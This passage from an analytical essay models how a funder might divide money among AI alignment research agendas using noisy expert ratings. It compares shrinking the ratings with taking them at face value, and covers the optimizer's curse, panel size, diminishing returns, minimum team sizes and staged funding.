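The exponent for shrinkage is never negative, so shrinkage never does worse than an equal split in expectation. This holds even without bell curves, because a funder who correctly works out the expected value of every possible budget can always choose the equal split, and will choose something else only if that has a higher expected value. Shrinkage and the equal split tie only when r is zero.

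Face-value allocation beats an equal split only if r is above one half. Below that, the funder would do better to ignore the ratings and split the money equally.

| α = 0.5, σ = 1 | Shrinkage | Face value |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| r = 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| r = 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.46 |

When r is 0.2, roughly the estimate for a single AI safety expert's rating, allocating with shrinkage achieves just over 10% more than an equal split, while taking the ratings at face value achieves only 22% of what an equal split would. Perfect ratings would achieve 65% more than an equal split.

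Because returns diminish, a funder without ratings would need a 22% larger budget to match a 10% gain from using them. A funder could spend up to 18% of its budget on collecting ratings and still do better than an equal split.

### How much agendas differ

The gains are larger if agendas differ more. With σ at 2 and r still at 0.2, shrinkage gains 49%, and face-value allocation loses almost everything.

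Nobody knows σ for alignment agendas, but it can be estimated for other fields. Scherer and Harhoff (2000) found in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that the top 10% of innovations in their samples captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. If returns are lognormal, σ for these innovations would be between about 1.2 and 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023), the best of about 100 health interventions in one data set was around 50 times as cost-effective as the median, which implies a σ of about 1.6.

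Both figures probably overstate how widely agendas differ. The returns on an innovation include luck that no expert could have foreseen, whereas a_i is an agenda's expected value. Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates spread them further apart than the true values. Assuming σ = 1 is cautious, but not obviously wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

Face-value allocation does badly because of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed. If a decision-maker estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, because an option is more likely to come top if its error is favourable. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero, estimated with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages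 about 0.85, and with thirty options it averages about 2.

The disappointment is smaller when the options really do differ. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, though the decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally gave the disappointment as 0.22, but corrected it in 2007 because a programming error had affected their simulation.

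*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had worked independently on the same problem, stresses that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the choice wrong. A funder who picks a single agenda therefore loses nothing by taking the ratings at face value if they are all equally reliable.

A funder who divides a budget does lose by taking ratings at face value, because the split depends on how large each agenda's lead appears to be. Suppose two agendas' ratings differ by one standard deviation, with r at 0.2, σ at 1 and α at 0.5. At face value, the higher-rated agenda looks 9.4 times as good as the other and gets 87 times the money. The best estimate is that it is 1.6 times as good and should get 2.4 times the money. The face-value funder correctly identifies the better bet, but gives it so much that most of the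 extra money achieves very little.

Few funders would do anything so extreme, partly because they don't read a five-point scale this way. In O'Brien's survey, individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, if the guess about variation within areas is right. With the same values of r and σ, one point then corresponds to an apparent sevenfold difference in quality. For each extra point from a single rater, face-value allocation would multiply an agenda's budget by 55, and shrinkage would multiply it by 2.2. A funder who makes budgets proportional to scores gives a 5 only 25% more than a 4. By the formula for general k, that gains about 5%, roughly half of what shrinkage gains. Proportional budgets vary too little with the ratings in this case, even though they look like naive trust in them.

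Unequal reliability can also put the wrong agenda on top. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One is labelled 50, and its label is nearly exact. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60. All nine actually contain 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best. In the same way, an agenda rated by three people can rank above a better one rated by thirty.

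As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose "disciplined skepticism", which combines each estimate with a prior expectation. When the errors in estimates of agendas follow a bell curve, this amounts to shrinking each estimate toward that expectation.

### How many raters it takes

Averaging several experts' ratings raises r, so with a large enough panel, even allocating by the ratings at face value beats an equal split. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives exactly 0.5, the break-even point, for the average of four independent raters, so the panel needs at least five.

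| Independent raters | Panel reliability | Shrinkage | Face value | Face value, if half the agreement is shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 0.78 |

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,561 reviews of 280 grant applications. The average of the reviewers' scores predicted the funding board's decision much better than one reviewer's score did, with no material gain past four reviewers. This suggests that grant panels don't need more than four reviewers. But the value of research is harder to predict than a board's decision, so adding reviewers may keep helping past four.

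The last column of the table assumes that the variance of the experts' shared bias equals the variance of true value. In the model, r is the squared correlation between the panel's rating and the truth. As the panel grows, the noise disappears but the bias remains, so r approaches one half without exceeding it, and taking the ratings at face value never beats an equal split, however many raters there are.

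Measured reliability would not reveal this, because it counts shared bias as signal. Suppose a funder shrinks each average by its measured reliability. If shared bias is as large as true value, the correct r is half the measured one, so the funder sets k to exactly 2r. The exponent k − k²/(2r) is then zero, and the funder does no better or worse than with an equal split, whatever the panel's size. If the funder knew how large the bias was and shrank further, a panel of sixteen would still gain 22%. If the bias is larger than true value and the funder doesn't correct for it, the funder does worse than an equal split.

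In O'Brien's survey, the average ratings of research areas have an estimated reliability of 0.57. If the raters shared no bias, shrinking the ratings would gain about 33% over an equal split, and taking them at face value would gain about 13%. But the variance of shared bias would only have to exceed about 14% of the variance of true value for taking the ratings at face value to do worse than an equal split.

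Results from other fields also suggest that r may be low. A correlation of 0.2 between ratings and true value means an r of only 0.04, and shrinkage would then gain just 2%. A funder who relied on one rater and used a measured reliability of 0.2 would lose 26%, because most of the agreement it trusted would be bias. The correlations from other fields came from small groups or from research that had already passed a selection, so they may understate how well experts can judge a broad range of agendas, but they are the closest anyone has come to measuring r.

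### When the disagreement comes from premises

Agreement can also understate what experts know. Suppose a disputed premise about future AI determines two thirds of the variance in the agendas' true value. Half the experts hold the right premise. The other half hold the opposite one, so they get this part of every agenda's value exactly backwards. All the experts agree about the remaining third, apart from one-off errors large enough to lower the reliability of a single rating to 0.2. An analyst would count the dispute over the premise as noise.

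Averaging a large panel removes the disputed part, because the two camps cancel out. With σ at 1 and α at 0.5, a funder who follows the average gains 18% over an equal split. A funder who asks only experts in the right camp gains 65%, and one who asks only the wrong camp achieves 43% of what an equal split would. Choosing a camp at random would gain about 4% on average, much less than following the whole panel's average.

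The funder should therefore back a camp outright only if it is more than about 62% sure that the camp is right. If it is less sure, it can do better by weighting the camps by their probabilities, as in the earlier two-expert example. Either way, it needs separate ratings from each camp, which a table of averages doesn't supply.

### How quickly returns diminish

The choice of 0.5 for α has a large effect on the results. With r at 0.2 and σ at 1:

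| α | Shrinkage | Face value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.01 |

If returns diminish very quickly, ratings hardly matter, because money does nearly as much good anywhere as long as every agenda gets some. If returns diminish slowly, both the ratings and any mistakes in them matter a great deal.

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, used the same kind of power function to relate Canadian researchers' grants to their publications and citations. Most of their exponent estimates were between 0.2 and 0.8, but one was 1.14. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, did much the same for 12,720 researchers in Quebec and got exponents of 0.08 to 0.32. When they removed outliers, at most 4% of the researchers, the range became 0.27 to 1.22. Because a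 few unusual people change the estimates this much, we can't tell from them whether α is nearer to 0.2 or to 1.

These studies may also overstate the effect of money, because better researchers tend to win bigger grants. Fortin and Currie found no predictable increase in output among researchers whose funding had grown.

An agenda also differs from a researcher because it can use extra money to hire a second team, while one person has only so many hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an exponent of 3/4 for how technological progress responds to the number of researchers, while economists' estimates of how new knowledge responds to research resources average about 0.2. An alignment agenda with ten people probably has a higher α than one with five hundred, since newcomers are less likely to duplicate existing work.

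The formula gives a threshold of one half for every α, but this is misleading when α is close to 1. The optimal budget then puts nearly everything into the top-rated agenda. Shrinkage doesn't change which agenda that is, so the two funders make almost the same choice. With ten agendas and r at 0.2, the top-rated one is on average about 1.9 times as good as a random one, so giving it all the money beats an equal split if α is above about 0.73. The formula doesn't capture this because it assumes an endless list of agendas.

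### A short list of agendas

On an endless list, some agenda will always be overrated by an enormous factor, and a face-value funder will give it most of the money. A list of ten is unlikely to contain an error that large. Numerical integration of the same model, with r at 0.2, σ at 1 and α at 0.5, shows how much the length of the list matters.

| Agendas | Shrinkage | Face value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
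| 10 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| Endless list | 1.11 | 0.22 |

A funder who takes ratings at face value when dividing money among twenty agendas would lose about a quarter of the benefit of an equal split, rather than more than three quarters. The threshold is also lower. With ten agendas, taking ratings at face value does as well as an equal split when r is about a third, which requires two independent raters if a single rating has a reliability of 0.2. With twenty agendas, the break-even r is about 0.36.

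Once there are about ten agendas, the gain from shrinkage hardly depends on the list's length. The main effect of a short list is that overconfidence does less harm.

### Teams that need a minimum size

The model lets a funder give every agenda a little money and assumes that even a tiny budget achieves something, but research teams often need a minimum size. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that small groups often fail to reach the critical mass at which researchers learn from one another. Fortin and Currie saw signs of a threshold at about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, below which extra money made no difference, though they had too little data to be sure.

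Suppose there are twenty agendas but only enough money for ten viable teams. An equal split would leave every team too small, so the realistic alternative to using ratings is drawing lots. With r at 0.2 and σ at 1, the ten highest-rated agendas will achieve about a third more than ten drawn at random. If the money covers only the top quarter, the advantage is about 64%. The funder uses only the ranking, so the ratings don't need to be shrunk as long as they are equally reliable.

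Errors also matter less when choosing among whole agendas. In *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) studied how to choose which groups of people should get a treatment when there is only enough money for some of them. A rough estimate is enough to sort the groups far above or below the cut-off. Groups close to it have similar values, so confusing them barely lowers the total benefit. Getting within a fraction ε of the best possible total usually takes a number of observations that grows with 1/ε, whereas estimating every group's value to within ε takes a number that grows with 1/ε². Reducing the error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as much data for the allocation and a hundred times as much for the estimates. Their result assumes unbiased data, and it fails if too many groups lie at a middling distance from the cut-off.

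Wang tested whether rankings beat a lottery, using 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. For a fixed number of extra places, ranking the rejected papers by average score selected papers that were later cited more than those chosen at random, so reviewers' scores contained some information even about rejected papers. Ranking by how far one enthusiastic reviewer stood out from the others did about as well as the lottery. Citations are a poor measure of value, and Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, while funders usually remove weak proposals first.

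A funder with enough money for every team can also use ratings only to exclude the weakest agendas, then split the money equally among the rest. In the model, with r at 0.2 and α at 0.5, dropping the lowest-rated tenth gains only about 1%. Dropping half loses 5%, because the funder gives up the high returns on the first money each excluded team would have received. With four raters and an r of 0.5, dropping half gains about 8%, compared with 28% for shrinkage, because screening discards most of the information in the ratings.

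### Agendas that need one another

The model adds up the benefits of different agendas, as if each worked alone. If the benefits multiply instead, as in the earlier argument for an even split, the agendas' qualities combine into one constant factor, so even perfect ratings would not change the best way to divide the budget.

If progress depends on the weakest part, the parts rated higher in quality should get less money. Suppose a plan needs both a method of detecting deception and a method of removing it, and it works only as well as the less developed of the two. Detection yields 4 units per $1 million and removal yields 1. With $10 million, an equal split gives 20 units of detection and 5 of removal, so the plan reaches level 5. Dividing the money in proportion to quality, 4 to 1, gives detection $8 million and removal $2 million, and the plan reaches only level 2. The best split gives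 detection $2 million and removal $8 million, which brings both to 8 units.

In *We can do better than argmax*, Gavin suggests sorting crises by how many things have to go right. Some need a single solution, and others need perhaps eight of ten pieces in place. If alignment is more like the second kind, experts should say which pieces are missing, not just which work is best. Most agendas are partly substitutes and partly complements, so an equal split works better across the necessary parts of a plan than among rival ways of doing the same part.

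### A field that needs only one success

At the other extreme, one agenda that works may be enough. Suppose each agenda's chance of failure is e^(−a_i·x_i^α) and the agendas fail independently. The chance that all fail is then e^(−Σ a_i·x_i^α), so the same allocation does best when there are many agendas.

How much the allocation matters depends on how likely an equal split is to succeed. If an equal split has a 10% chance of at least one success, shrinking the ratings with r at 0.2 raises it to 11%, and taking them at face value on an endless list lowers it to about 2%. If an equal split has a 90% chance, shrinking raises it to about 92%, and taking the ratings at face value lowers it to about 40%. When success is already likely, ratings can add little, but overconfidence in them can greatly lower the chance of success.

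As in AE Studio's model, the result depends heavily on how independent the agendas are. If all the highly rated agendas rely on one premise, the funder should spread its money further than the formula implies. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that a funder often has to support a fairly large number of projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success. Fortin and Currie's figures also support spreading money. The best paper from a researcher with a double grant had on average 14% fewer citations than the best paper from two researchers with one grant each. But they assume that the funder can't tell which researchers are more promising, which is the point in dispute.

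### A reliability nobody knows

A funder has to guess r, and the guess will be wrong. For general k, the exponent k − k²/(2r) is positive when k is less than 2r, so the funder still beats an equal split unless it trusts the ratings at least twice as much as they deserve. Taking the ratings at face value means setting k to 1, which beats an equal split only when r is above one half.

Underestimating r reduces the gain less than overestimating it. If the true value is 0.2 and the funder uses 0.1, it gains about 8% instead of 11%. If it uses 0.4, it gains nothing. A funder who is unsure should therefore move its allocation closer to an equal split, but not all the way there. For a single AI safety rating, for example, estimates of reliability ranged from 0.13 to 0.26, depending on the guess about variation within areas. Using 0.13 would gain something as long as the true r were above 0.065.

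Choosing the average to shrink toward is also a judgment. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, face the same problem at Meta, where teams pick the best-looking of many online experiments and then overestimate its effect. They warn that the usual Bayesian correction is sensitive to the prior, and propose varying the amount of shrinkage by experiment. An alignment funder lacks Meta's long record of past experiments from which to learn a sensible prior, and will underfund a truly exceptional agenda if it shrinks its estimate of that agenda toward an average based on mediocre ones.

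### Learning from early results

The model assumes a single funding decision that is never revised. Real funders can move money after seeing results, which gives them a reason to keep more agendas going. Gavin recommends that a community spread its effort widely at first and concentrate it as it learns. Gavin adds that this advice is for a community dividing most of its resources, not for a single donor adding a little at the margin.

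With r at 0.2 and α at 0.5, shrinking the ratings still gives an agenda at the 10th percentile about a third as much money as one in the middle, which may be enough to produce evidence. Taking the ratings at face value would give it 0.3% as much, and the funder would never find out whether it had misjudged the agenda.

Starting with an equal split could still be worthwhile if the funder learned more from it. Suppose the funder spends half its budget now, with r at 0.2, and half later, when results from the early work have raised r to 0.5. Using shrinkage both times gains about 19% overall. Splitting the first half equally gives up that half's gain of 11%, so it does better only if the extra evidence raises the later r above about 0.66. That might happen if the low-rated agendas were the ones experts knew least about.

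Researchers know things about their own agendas that a funder doesn't, but they also want money. Liu (2026), in *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review*, models a funder and an applicant who privately knows a project's quality and always prefers a larger grant. If there is only one decision and no outside evidence, every applicant will claim to be excellent, so the funder can do no better than offer everyone the same amount. An expected review changes this, because good projects are more likely to pass. In the arrangement that is best for the funder, applicants who claim higher quality get more at first than those who claim less, but get less than them after a bad review. This lets the funder use applicants' private knowledge to set the initial grants.

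For an alignment funder, that would mean offering researchers a choice between a modest steady grant and a larger one with a demanding checkpoint. It would work only if the checkpoint gave real evidence of quality, which is easier to arrange for an interpretability tool than for agent foundations. Liu also assumes that applicants know how good their projects are. Researchers who overrate their agenda would choose the larger grant too.
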